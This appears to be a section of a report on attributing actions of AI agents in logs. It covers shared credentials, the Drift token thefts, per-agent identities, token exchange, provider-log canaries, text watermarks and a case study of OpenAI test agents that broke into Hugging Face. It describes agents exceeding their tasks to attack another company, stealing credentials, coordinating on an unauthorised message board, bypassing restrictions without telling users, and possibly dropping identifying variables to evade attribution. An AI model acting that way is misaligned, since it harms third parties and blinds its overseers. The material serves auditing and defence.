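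A much larger survey found a lower rate of sharing. Help Net Security's *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (2026) reports on a survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives by Postman, which makes software for building and testing APIs (the interfaces through which programs call each other). Of those surveyed, 30% let agents log in with the same credentials as any other program, and about a third gave every agent its own identity. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap between 43% and 30% doesn't show that sharing has declined.

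Postman's results also suggest that good organisation doesn't prevent sharing. Companies that design their APIs before the surrounding software were more likely to keep an inventory of agents and to give each one an identity. Yet 43.2% of them let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of other companies. The first group also runs many more agents, which probably explains part of the difference. Postman cautions that the survey shows only a correlation, and that executives, who were more common in the first group, may not know what their teams do every day.

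### Narrowing ten agents to two

When a log gives only a shared name, an auditor can list everyone who could have produced the record and remove those whom other evidence rules out. Those who remain are the candidate set.

Under the arrangement in the first line of the table, someone using svc-finance changed the bank details of supplier 31186 at 16:42:10. The auditor finds no approval, and the software that runs the agents failed to log anything that afternoon. The auditor still has the job records from the system that starts the agents, which list when each run began and ended, and the company's list of the tools each agent may use.

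| Evidence | Agents excluded | Agents left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten agents share svc-finance | None | 10 |
| Job records contain no run at 16:42 for seven of them | 7 | 3 |
| One of the three, "invoice-report", has only tools that read data | 1 | 2 |

The remaining agents are "supplier-data" and "payment-repair", which corrects payments that a bank has rejected.

The seven exclusions are only as reliable as the job records. If an employee started an agent by hand to test it, the system that normally starts agents may have no record of the run. A tool that an agent started can also keep working after the run ends, so a tool from a run that ended at 16:30 could still have used that run's token at 16:42. If the two systems' clocks differ by a few seconds, the auditor shouldn't exclude an agent whose run ended at 16:42:08.

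The exclusion of "invoice-report" depends on the job records, because the tool list describes only the agent's normal configuration. If a developer tried out a version with a tool for changing bank details that afternoon, and the job records omit that run, the list can't rule the agent out. The job records need to contain every run of the agent and the configuration each run used. The auditor must also check that the list dates from that day and that the agent could not act outside its tools, since svc-finance itself has permission to edit suppliers.

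Small doubts about each exclusion add up. If each of the eight exclusions has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99^8, or about 8%. But the errors may not be independent. If the seven agents without a run all report to the same server, the chance of an error among them could be as low as 1%, but a fault in that server would return all seven to the candidate set, expanding it from two to nine.

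The list also started with the ten agents that are supposed to use the account. It should include any administrator who can read the credential, any retired agent that kept a copy, and anyone who stole it. Before reporting that one of two agents made the change, the auditor has to establish who else could have obtained a token for svc-finance.

Narrowing the candidates from ten agents to two helps, because the company can examine two agents in an afternoon. But the action is still unattributed, and it counts for no more in Nian and colleagues' measure of attribution completeness than it did with ten candidates.

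### Why the usual suspect is a poor guess

Past behaviour isn't enough to settle which agent made the change. Suppose older logs show that the two agents made 200 bank changes in the past year, and "supplier-data" made 190 of them. If the auditor picked one of those 200 at random, there would be a 95% chance that "supplier-data" had made it, but that figure may not apply to the change in question.

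But the change to supplier 31186 had no approval, and the 200 were nearly all routine. What matters is how often each agent makes a change like this one. Suppose "supplier-data" makes an unapproved change once in 1,000 changes and "payment-repair" once in 50:

| Agent | Changes a year | Unapproved, per change | Expected unapproved changes a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "supplier-data" | 190 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.19 |
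| "payment-repair" | 10 | 1 in 50 | 0.20 |

The two agents are now about equally likely to be responsible. The 95% figure would be right only if both agents made unapproved changes at the same rate, and an auditor rarely has enough past cases to know whether they do. An attacker who had stolen the credential would also have reason to imitate the agent that usually makes such changes.

Evidence about the particular change is more useful. An email to "supplier-data" at 16:41 asking for the new account number would be strong evidence that it made the change. A second suspicious change can also help. Suppose that, on another day, either "supplier-data" or a refunds agent redirected a different supplier's payments to the same new account. If a single agent made both changes, it must be "supplier-data", the only candidate for both. However, the same fraudulent message could have reached two agents,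 so the auditor would have to state in the report that the conclusion assumes a single agent.

### A log that named the wrong session

In the examples so far, the true actor was one of those that normally use the name in the log. Baig and colleagues found a case where it wasn't. They ran 373 trials, each in its own session, and their server logged every call under the session whose credential the agent presented. Some agents used a neighbouring session's credential, so the server logged their calls under that session. As a result, one agent that had refused a malicious instruction appeared in the log to have obeyed it.

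The researchers found the misattributed calls by comparing timestamps. Each trial ran once and lasted minutes, so a call logged under a trial's session long before or after that trial had to come from elsewhere. They don't report how many they found. They claim that most audit logs in commercial use would contain the same error, but they offer no survey of such logs. Still, any system that copies a name from a credential will log the wrong name when another party uses that credential.

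Timestamps would be less useful in the example company, because an agent that runs all day has no quiet period in which a stray call would stand out. If "payment-repair" used a busy agent's credential, its calls would be mixed in with hundreds of legitimate ones. Giving each agent its own identity, which the next section discusses, therefore helps only if agents can't get one another's credentials.

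The agents' own accounts wouldn't have revealed the problem either. In twelve other trials, an agent bypassed a restriction to get another hotel's data, and it never mentioned this in its answer to the user.

### The Drift thefts

In August 2025, thieves used the tokens of an AI chatbot to copy data from hundreds of companies. The chatbot, Salesloft's Drift, answers visitors on corporate websites. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records, through OAuth tokens, which let one application act in another without a person's password. The thieves broke into Salesloft's systems and obtained tokens for many customers at once, so Salesforce received their requests with the credentials of an application that the victims trusted.

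In Google's warning, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that the thefts began by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. SC Media reports that the thefts affected more than 700 organisations. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect the application but didn't mention the stolen tokens. Google published its warning on 26 August.

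Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a detailed reconstruction. All the actions below used the Salesloft integration's stolen credential.

| August 2025 (UTC) | Action in Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
| --- | --- |
| 12th, 22:14 | Logs in and lists every type of data |
| 13th, 19:33 | Retrieves the structure of the support cases and queries them |
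| 14th, from 00:17 | Counts accounts, contacts and users, and checks how many requests Salesforce allows |
| 16th, 19:28 | Counts the support cases |
| 17th, 11:11 | Logs in from a new address and copies the text of the cases in just over three minutes |
| 17th, 11:15 | Deletes the job that made the copy |

Network addresses, user agents and behaviour distinguished the thieves' requests from the chatbot's. The requests came from two addresses at commercial hosting companies, and Google's list for other victims adds 18 exit points of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Some of the user agents, short texts that programs send to identify themselves, were those of general-purpose scripting tools, and one was "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0". The thieves also counted every user and then copied the whole archive of support cases, which a program that passes on messages from website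 visitors has little reason to do.

Larsen and colleagues advised other customers to use the same evidence by searching for the published addresses and user agents and reviewing unusual activity by the Drift connection's user, including the queries it ran. Deleting the copying job removed the most obvious record, but Google found the logs intact, and Cloudflare could reconstruct the theft from what remained.

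None of this alerted Cloudflare to the intrusion. The first login was on 12 August, and the company began to respond on 23 August, after Salesforce and Salesloft had notified it. Until then, the activity appeared in the records under the name of an approved integration.

The thieves were also easier to spot than they might have been. They could have used the chatbot's user agent, since the sender can put any text in that field, and they could have copied the cases slowly over several weeks. A chatbot integration makes much the same requests every day, so an investigator has a clear pattern to compare against. An agent that writes its own queries has a less regular pattern, so an intruder using its credential could be harder to spot.

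Even the successful reconstruction only partly established who acted. Cloudflare could identify the credential and the sequence of actions, and could tell that the chatbot hadn't performed them, but it could not name the people responsible. Google calls them UNC6395 and Cloudflare calls them GRUB1, but both names are labels for a pattern of activity. Salesloft held the evidence of how they obtained the tokens. A later section covers investigations that depend on two organisations' records.

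### Whether it matters which agent acted

A company might reply that it doesn't need to identify which agent made the change to supplier 31186. The change redirected the supplier's money whichever agent made it, and the finance department is responsible because it owns svc-finance and chose to let ten agents use it.

For some purposes, it is right to hold an account's owner responsible for what is done through the account. Cloudflare took the same view of its own responsibility when it wrote that "we own the consequences" of the tools it selects. This rule also saves the victim from waiting for an investigation and gives the owner a reason to stop sharing the account.

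The rule is harder to apply when the ten agents belong to different departments, or when the account's formal owner is an administrator who created it years ago. It can be unfair when an agent runs on an employee's login, because the employee would answer for actions caused by a colleague's instruction or a fault in the agent. Companies haven't settled on who should be responsible. In Baron's survey, 28% of respondents said security or IT is held responsible for an agent's unintended action, 25% said the developers, 18% the business or product owner and only 6% the user who started the agent. Another 9% said several teams shared the responsibility, and 15% didn't know.

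Even if the rule about liability is clear, the company still needs to find the cause. If a fraudulent email misled "supplier-data", the company needs to change how that agent handles emails. If "payment-repair" has a bug, a programmer needs to fix it. If someone stole the credential, neither repair will help. If the company just pays the supplier and closes the case, the fault remains, and the company won't know which agent's earlier changes to check for the same mistake.

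A shared identity also makes it harder to stop the damage. In Baron's survey, 49% of organisations cut off an agent's access by disabling the identity it uses, making this one of the two most common methods. Disabling svc-finance would also stop the other nine agents, including those that pay suppliers on time. The company would have to choose between halting much of its finance work and leaving the faulty agent running while it investigates.

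## Ways to restore attribution

If each of the ten agents had its own account, the example company could disable the faulty one and leave the other nine running. The accounting system would also log the agent's name instead of svc-finance. But separate accounts have to exist before the agent acts, and they don't show who asked for the action or which run carried it out. Other methods include putting the requester's name in the agent's token, searching the model provider's logs, and hiding a mark in the text the agent writes.

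### A separate identity for each agent

Microsoft's service for identifying agents is Entra Agent ID. According to the documentation for its late 2025 preview, a company defines a blueprint, a template for one type of agent, and creates as many agent identities from it as it needs. Each identity has an entry in the company's directory and a sponsor who is accountable for it. When an agent signs in, Entra logs its identity and marks the log entry as an agent's. An auditor can then identify the agent from the log and look up its sponsor in the directory.

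The agent identities have no passwords or keys. The blueprint holds the credential and uses it to obtain tokens for the identities created from it. If the example company created all ten finance agents from one blueprint, a thief who stole the blueprint's credential could obtain a token for any of them, and the log would show whichever agent's name the thief chose. An auditor should therefore ask how many identities each credential can obtain tokens for, as well as how many identities there are.

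Workload identity reduces the dependence on stored secrets. A running program, or workload, requests a credential from an identity service. The service checks with the platform where and how the program is running, then issues a certificate or token that expires soon afterwards. In late 2026, AWS offered a preview of such identities for agents, according to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*. The preview distinguishes between agents that use the same IAM role (a set of permissions that many programs can take on) and lets customers attribute actions to each agent in CloudTrail. A company whose ten agents share an account like svc-finance could keep the shared permissions and still see each agent identified in the log. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that AWS also announced a verifiable identity for every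 agent and sub-agent at its annual conference. These are product announcements, with no measurements of how often the resulting logs identify the right agent.

The platform can verify which program ran and where, but not which instructions the model followed. Two agents in the same container may get the same identity, and an agent may keep the same identity after a developer rewrites its instructions.

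Giving each agent its own identity also doesn't identify the run that made a change. Suppose the log entry for the change to supplier 31186 had included the agent name "payment-repair", and three of that agent's runs were in progress at 16:42, each dealing with a different rejected payment. The auditor would know which agent to examine, but not which run had made the change or what that run had read beforehand.

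The company can solve this by sending a run ID with every request and having the accounting system log it. The auditor can also match runs to requests by token ID, if the agent's software logs the ID of the token each run used and the accounting system logs the ID of the token it received. This fails when runs share a token. Many software libraries keep a token and reuse it until it expires, often for about an hour, so all three runs might have used the same one.

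### Tokens that name both the person and the agent

RFC 8693, a 2020 extension to OAuth (the standard behind the Drift chatbot's tokens), defines token exchange, in which a program trades tokens it already holds for a new one. The new token can name two parties. Suppose an employee, M. Keller, asks "supplier-data" to correct a supplier's account number:

1. Keller signs in to the chat application, which receives a token with her name as the subject.
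2. The agent's software has its own token, with "supplier-data" as the subject.
3. The software sends both tokens to the identity system and asks for one that the accounting system will accept.
4. The identity system checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Keller. If so, it issues the new token.
5. The software submits the change with the new token, and the accounting system can log both names.

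Without its expiry time and signature, the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://id.example.com",
  "aud": "accounting",
  "sub": "m.keller",
  "act": { "sub": "supplier-data" }
}
```

The "sub" claim at the top identifies the person on whose behalf the agent acts, and the "act" claim identifies the agent. If "supplier-data" passes the job on to "payment-repair", another exchange can produce a token that contains the whole delegation chain:

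```
"sub": "m.keller",
"act": { "sub": "payment-repair",
         "act": { "sub": "supplier-data" } }
```

The outer "act" identifies the current actor, and the inner one identifies the agent that acted before it. RFC 8693 requires the receiving system to base its access decision only on the current actor and the token's top-level claims. Earlier actors are included only for information. A system can therefore follow the standard without logging that "supplier-data" was involved. An auditor should look at an actual log entry before relying on the chain.

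The agent's token is optional in the exchange. If the software sends only Keller's token, the identity system may return one that names only her, which the standard calls impersonation, as opposed to delegation. The accounting log would then look as if she had made the change herself. So a company can use token exchange and still have logs that don't show whether an agent or an employee made a change.

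Even a token with both names shows only that the identity system allowed the agent to act for Keller, not that she asked for this particular change. The agent's software can reuse the token until it expires, and if a fraudulent email misleads the agent before then, the log entry will still contain her name. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues similarly criticise an earlier proposal for delegation tokens for agents because it covers the moment of authorisation but not the rest of the run.

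Many runs start without a request from an employee. An outsider's email triggered the bank change in the first section, and a schedule starts the tax agent every January, so neither run has an employee's token to exchange. Naming the agent alone and logging the trigger separately is more accurate than putting the agent's owner in the "sub" claim. An auditor would read the owner's name there as evidence that the owner had requested the change.

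RFC 8693 is a finished standard, but much of the work specific to agents was still at the draft or comment stage in 2026. In one IETF draft, transaction tokens would carry a unique ID through all internal services that handle a request, which would help an auditor identify the run. Individual engineers have submitted a draft extending the tokens to agents, but anyone can submit such a draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless renewed. Another IETF protocol in development, Web Bot Auth, lets a website check who provides an agent by verifying signed requests. Biometric Update notes that the protocol doesn't establish whether the agent's user authorised a particular action.

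NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper in February 2026 on applying existing identity standards to agents. One of its topics was how to link an agent's actions to the person who authorised them. NIST asked for comments on the paper and set no requirements in it, so an auditor can't use it to pass or fail a company.

### Telling an engineer from an agent on the same laptop

Coding agents often run on an engineer's laptop with the engineer's own access to the company's cloud systems, so the cloud log records the engineer's identity even when the agent acted. AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions* describes how CloudTrail can already log a user's ID in a field called "OnBehalfOf", but this field identifies only the person, not the agent.

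*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, December 2026) demonstrates a way to include the agent in attribution. It relies on environment variables, which are named settings that a program passes to other programs it starts. Several coding agents put an ID for the current session in these variables. Claude Code, for example, sets CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID.

When a command on the laptop needs access to AWS, a helper program looks for such variables and then requests a token from the company's identity provider. The token identifies the user and, if the helper found an agent, the agent and its session. AWS copies these details into CloudTrail. In Steele's sample record, the user is "aidan" and the agent is "amp", a commercial coding agent. The record also contains the session ID, the laptop's serial number and the value "env", which means that the evidence for the agent's involvement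 came from environment variables. This entry identifies the credential, the person, the agent and the session, while the svc-finance entry identified only the credential.

An auditor can use the session ID to find the agent's transcript and see what the agent was trying to do, if the transcript still exists. By default, Claude Code's transcripts expire two months before CloudTrail's event history does, so the log may contain session IDs whose transcripts are gone.

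The weak point is that the agent's software has to declare itself. The demonstration uses App Attest, a macOS feature, to prove to the identity provider that the request comes from an unaltered copy of the helper. This stops an agent from substituting a fake helper, but the genuine helper can still receive misleading information. Steele notes that a malicious agent could start a command without the variables and detach it from its parent process. He calls the detection "best-effort" and presents it as a way to improve operations, not a security barrier. He also says an AI system wrote all the code and he hasn't reviewed it closely.

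An entry that names an agent is therefore better evidence than one that doesn't. To pass as an agent, a person would have to set the variables themselves, and few have a reason to. But if the entry names no agent, the engineer may have typed the command, or an agent may have run it in a way that lost the variables, perhaps by scheduling it for later. The auditor shouldn't report such an entry as proof that a human acted.

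The label might also become less accurate once the company uses it to control access. Steele suggests that a company could let engineers read certain files but refuse the same requests from their agents. An agent that runs into this restriction would have a reason to drop the variables, and Baig and colleagues' hotel experiment, described in the previous section, shows that some agents do bypass restrictions to finish a task.

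### Tracing a stranger's agent through the provider's logs

Identities and tokens don't help with an agent that belongs to an unknown outsider. Suppose somebody's agent keeps emailing the example company with false requests to change suppliers' bank details. The company has the emails but doesn't know whose agent wrote them. If the agent uses a commercial model, the provider has a log that links each session to a customer's account but doesn't know which sessions produced the emails.

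Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to connect the two. Their protocol uses a canary, which is a distinctive signal placed where the agent will read it. An authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, carries out most of the steps:

1. It puts the canary in something the agent is likely to read, such as a reply to one of its emails.
2. It notes when the agent read it.
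3. It sends the canary and a narrow time window to each participating provider.
4. Each provider searches its sessions from that window and produces a ranked list of matches.
5. The provider warns or suspends the account, or gives the authority the results for further investigation.

The simplest canary is an unusual string, such as the reference number RMA-7T4Q19. If the agent's software passes the reply to the model unchanged, the provider can find the canary by searching for the exact string. In Chocron and colleagues' tests without filtering, the search found every such string in conversations and in simulated hacking targets. But ordinary processing can remove the string. For example, software that extracts the main text from a web page may discard hidden fields, so visible text or a filename is a better place for it.

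A malicious owner could use software to rewrite everything before it reaches the model, which would destroy the string, so the authority uses semantic canaries for this case. These are properties of the content, such as a caller's mood or a page's layout and purpose. A single property is too common to identify a session, so the authority draws k properties at random from a larger set of n and keeps the selection secret. The provider reports a match if a session contains at least m of the k.

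Without knowing which properties were selected, the owner would have to suppress n − m + 1 of the n properties to be certain of avoiding a match. In the conversation test, n was 30 and m was 3, so the owner would have to suppress 28. The properties are supposed to matter to the agent's task, so suppressing that many should also make the agent worse at it.

The evaluation covered three settings: 200,000 artificial twelve-turn conversations, real web pages from a public archive, and 15 hacking exercises attempted by an agent. The researchers trained detectors to recognise the properties and measured how often the detectors matched marked and unmarked inputs. They then tried three forms of evasion: rephrasing everything, rewriting every property from the full set that the owner's software could find, and discarding any input that contained too many of those properties. The table gives the results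 without evasion and for the two kinds of rewriting. These results use five selected properties, and a match required three of them in conversations and four in the other settings.

| Setting | Marked inputs found, no evasion | Found after rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked inputs wrongly matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
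| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting defeated the method in most conversations, even though the owner's software didn't have the list of five properties the authority had chosen. Conversations are short, so each property appears in few places, while a web page repeats its purpose in headings, menus and text. With nine properties instead of five, targeted rewriting lowered detection in conversations only from 100% to 84.7%. The rewriting also removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers from the messages and made them about twice as long, which would probably make a scam less effective.

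The owner can prevent every match by using software that discards any input containing at least m properties from the full set, but this would also discard many ordinary inputs. The researchers gave the owner the same detectors as the provider and set m to six, or seven in the hacking exercises. The software would then have discarded 84% of unmarked conversations, 46% of unmarked web pages and 43% of unmarked hacking sessions.

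Even with a low false match rate, a search can return many unrelated conversations. Suppose 10,000 conversations are active at a provider during the time window, and one of them belongs to the agent. At a false match rate of 1.5%, the search returns about 150 unrelated conversations and probably the right one. A stricter setting, which used nine properties and required six for a match, wrongly matched only 0.2% of unmarked conversations, but it also found only 79% of the marked ones. At that setting, the search would still return about 20 unrelated conversations.

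If the authority can contact the agent again with a new selection of properties, it can look for accounts that match both times. If false matches were independent, only two or three of the original 150 innocent accounts would match again. But they may not be, because a customer with many sessions is more likely to match in both windows. An unusual string avoids most of this problem, so it makes sense to try one before semantic canaries.

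Some of the measured accuracy may also come from the test design. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detectors more text, and Chocron and colleagues didn't compare marked and unmarked samples of equal length. Their false match rate for the hacking exercises is based on only 150 sessions. They also ran the tests on their own collections, so the results don't show how well the search would work on a commercial provider's logs.

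The protocol needs cooperation from the right provider, and the authority may not know which one that is. It doesn't cover agents whose owners run the model on their own computers. The provider must also still have a log of the text. For semantic searches, it must also keep the data its detectors use for at least as long as a request might take to arrive.

The authority can sometimes search for an exchange that has already happened. Chocron and colleagues count any sufficiently long passage of the agent's input as a canary if it is unique within the time window. If the example company answered one of the fraudulent emails last week, a sentence from that answer might therefore serve as a canary. If the company never replied, there may be nothing distinctive to search for until the agent writes again.

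A correct match identifies an account and a session, but not necessarily the culprit. Someone may have stolen the account's key, or a malicious web page may have redirected an honest customer's agent. If the account belongs to a company with 40 agents, the company also has to work out which one was responsible.

### Recovering authorship from the text alone

Sometimes several agents write parts of a document, and only the finished text survives. Suppose four of the example company's agents each draft part of a report to its bank, and one part contains a false figure. An employee pasted the text into an email, and the company has since deleted the log of which agent wrote each part.

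*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this situation, called implicit execution tracing, that hides a statistical mark in the text as each agent writes it. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from possible tokens with different probabilities. The method slightly raises some of these probabilities and lowers others, in a pattern set by the agent's own secret key and the preceding tokens. A single word doesn't reveal which agent wrote it, but over a longer passage the agent's choices tend to follow the pattern set by its key.

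The auditor has a register of all the keys. For each agent a, the auditor's program calculates a number x_j(a) that measures how well the token at position j fits that agent's key. It then averages this over a window of w tokens:

f(t, a) = [x_t(a) + x_(t+1)(a) + … + x_(t+w−1)(a)] / w.

The agent with the highest average is the likely author of that stretch. The program also tracks the gap between the two highest averages and places a boundary between authors where that gap changes sharply.

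The researchers tested this on recorded conversations among four, five or six agents, arranged as a chain, a star or a tree. Across the nine combinations, the new method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Two commercial language models, asked to identify which agent wrote each part of the unmarked text, each got no more than about a third of the tokens right. A statistical method that compared the unmarked text with a profile of each agent got 73–77% right. Two existing watermarking methods, adapted to give each agent its own key, scored between 2.4 and 8.5 percentage points below the new method.

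A second experiment tested a harder task, identifying which agent had caused a failure. It used different transcripts, from failed runs, and three procedures in which a language model looks for the responsible agent. The researchers removed the agents' names from the transcripts. To test the new method, they reconstructed the names from the marks before running the procedures.

| Procedure | Full transcript, no marks | Names removed, no marks | Names removed, then reconstructed from marks |
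| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read everything at once | 54.3% | 4.2% | 24.5% |
| Read step by step | 35.2% | 0% | 21.5% |
| Narrow down by halves | 44.1% | 0% | 22.0% |

Nian and colleagues cite these results in *Auditable Agents* as evidence that some accountability remains possible when logs are lost. The comparison with 0–4.2% somewhat overstates the benefit of the marks, because a procedure can hardly name the right agent from a transcript with no names. With the names kept but the boundaries between messages scrambled, the marks improved the results by only about 3 to 12 percentage points.

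A success rate of 21.5–24.5% means the procedure blamed the wrong agent, or none, more than three times in four. A random guess would be right 25% of the time in a team of four agents, though teams vary in size, so this isn't an exact benchmark for the experiment. An auditor could reasonably use such a result to decide which agent's settings to examine first, but couldn't defend a finding based on it.

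The first experiment's token accuracy of 85% is an average over whole conversations, so it doesn't mean there is an 85% chance that a particular agent wrote the false figure. The false figure may be only a few tokens long, and a short passage carries little of the mark. The program as described would also assign the sentence to a registered agent even if an employee or an unregistered agent wrote it.

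More importantly, the agent that wrote a passage may not have caused what it describes. The agent that wrote the false figure may have copied it from another agent or from a faulty database. The accounting system's log contains only an account number and a time, so it has no text that could carry a mark. As Nian and colleagues say in *Auditable Agents*, this kind of recovery can't check whether an agent followed a rule or repair an altered record.

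The company must also have marked the text in advance, which requires control over how the model chooses its tokens. Customers who use a model through a provider's ordinary interface often lack this control. Heavy rewriting erases the mark. Nian and colleagues assume that the agents cooperate, so they didn't test what happens if someone removes or forges a mark.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Needed before the event or usable after it | Actor identified | Trust required | Main failure |
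| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate identity for each agent | Before | Agent | The identity system, and agents that can't reach each other's credentials | Can't tell one run from another |
| Token with person and agent | Before | Person and agent; also the session if the token includes it | The identity system and, on a laptop, the agent's own declaration | Names someone who didn't ask for this action, or omits the agent |
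| Search of the provider's logs | After, if the logs survive; a planted canary must come before the agent reads it | Customer account and session | The provider and the authority | Deleted logs, false matches or a self-hosted model |
| Marks in the text | Before | Agent that wrote a passage | Whoever holds the keys, and agents that cooperate | Wrong author, or no usable text |

For the company's own agents, separate identities with a run ID in each request are probably the best place to start. The company can use them to answer the most common questions without depending on an outside party. Tokens that also name a person are worth adding where employees give agents tasks directly.

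None of these measures would help identify who changed supplier 31186, because the change has already been made under svc-finance. Searching the provider's logs might help, even though nobody planted a canary. If a model requested the change, its request contained the new account number, which is unlikely to appear in many other sessions at about 16:42. The company could search its stored responses for the number or ask the provider to do so. The instructions in the matching session would show whether the agent was "supplier-data" or "payment-repair". With OpenAI's default settings in 2025, the company would have had 30 days to search. If the stored responses were complete and none contained the number, the auditor would have reason to suspect that someone outside the ten agents had used the credential.

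## The Hugging Face intrusion: records split between two organisations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had logs of the intrusion but didn't know whose agents were responsible, while OpenAI had logs of its agents but didn't know they had attacked Hugging Face. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

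### What each company knew

Hugging Face cut off the intruders' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events, which the company attributed to an autonomous system of AI agents working through many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments). The company did not know which model the agents used. It thought the attacker could have used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

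According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its own data.

OpenAI's inquiry into its agents began separately on 19 July, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the company's research systems. Staff traced the activity to runs of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software, and began stopping the runs that day. They did not yet have evidence linking the activity to Hugging Face. The agents had also stored files in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face about them.

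Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the intrusion by asking for a routine precaution.

The matching credentials linked the two records but didn't prove that they described the same incident. The agents had found some Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet, where an unrelated intruder could also have found them. So OpenAI says the match made it possible that both companies were investigating one incident. Hugging Face then supplied two more matches from its own investigation: the name of an internal OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account. Two unrelated intruders would be unlikely to share all three.

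| Question | Hugging Face's records | OpenAI's records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happened on Hugging Face's systems? | Yes, in large part | Only what the agents attempted and what they saw in reply |
| Which credentials did the intruder take? | Those whose theft Hugging Face detected | Those that the agents had stored |
| Whose agents were they? | Not known on 16 July | Yes |
| What task did the agents have, and how did they reason? | No | Yes |

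The server name alone didn't establish that OpenAI was in control, because an intruder could have been using a server that belonged to another victim. OpenAI's transcripts contained the agents' side of the attack all along, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and before 20 July its staff had no reason to search their transcripts for Hugging Face.

OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to investigate. An alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A second alert on 5 July uncovered a serious compromise of an internal server. OpenAI took that server offline, made changes and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. It now says that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

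Deleting old logs was less of a threat here than in the Medicare portal case. The companies made the link 11 days after the first action that Hugging Face recovered. A 30-day log would therefore have covered everything, while a seven-day log would have lost nearly all of it.

### How many actions, and over how long

Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction on 27 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its main figures of about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The clusters group actions rather than agents, and an estimate of the number of agents involved had to come from OpenAI's side.

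Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face later corrected its description of how long the intrusion lasted. The whole recovered campaign took about four and a half days. The agents spent the first two days elsewhere, then entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and were inside for about two and a half days.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts of 3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130 actions, a total of 17,613. The first two days account for 4,914 of them, so the correction means that at most about 12,700 of the recovered actions can have taken place inside Hugging Face's systems.

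However, the total covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover. It worked mainly from logs that the agents had left on an outside sandbox, and compared these with its own platform's logs. Any action that left no trace in either is missing from the count. Hugging Face also deciphered most but not all of the encrypted content, so it knows that some actions occurred without knowing fully what they did. In its first announcement, Hugging Face referred loosely to "tens of thousands of automated actions", more than it ever counted.

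### Six days at OpenAI

Three outside researchers examined OpenAI's records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between late July and mid-August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

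OpenAI set the period it could investigate as 26 June to 13 July, which are dates A and B in the earlier rule for observation windows, but nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later.

The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

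For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for their authors among the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers found authors for only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

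OpenAI responded with a much larger set for the third visit, containing 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July, chosen because each included text that identified the message board. The two sets overlapped and together came to about 1,300 transcripts.

If the researchers had accepted the first selection, they would have missed most of the activity. They could detect the problem because they also had the messages, which OpenAI had not filtered by the same search. An auditor who receives only a selection of transcripts has no second record to check it against.

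### Matching messages to agents

The agents chose their own names on the board, so the researchers tried to trace messages to the runs that produced them. They randomly sampled another 100 messages and had an AI model search all 1,300 transcripts for the action that posted each one.

| Result | Messages, of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action | 6 |
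| Found neither | 1 |

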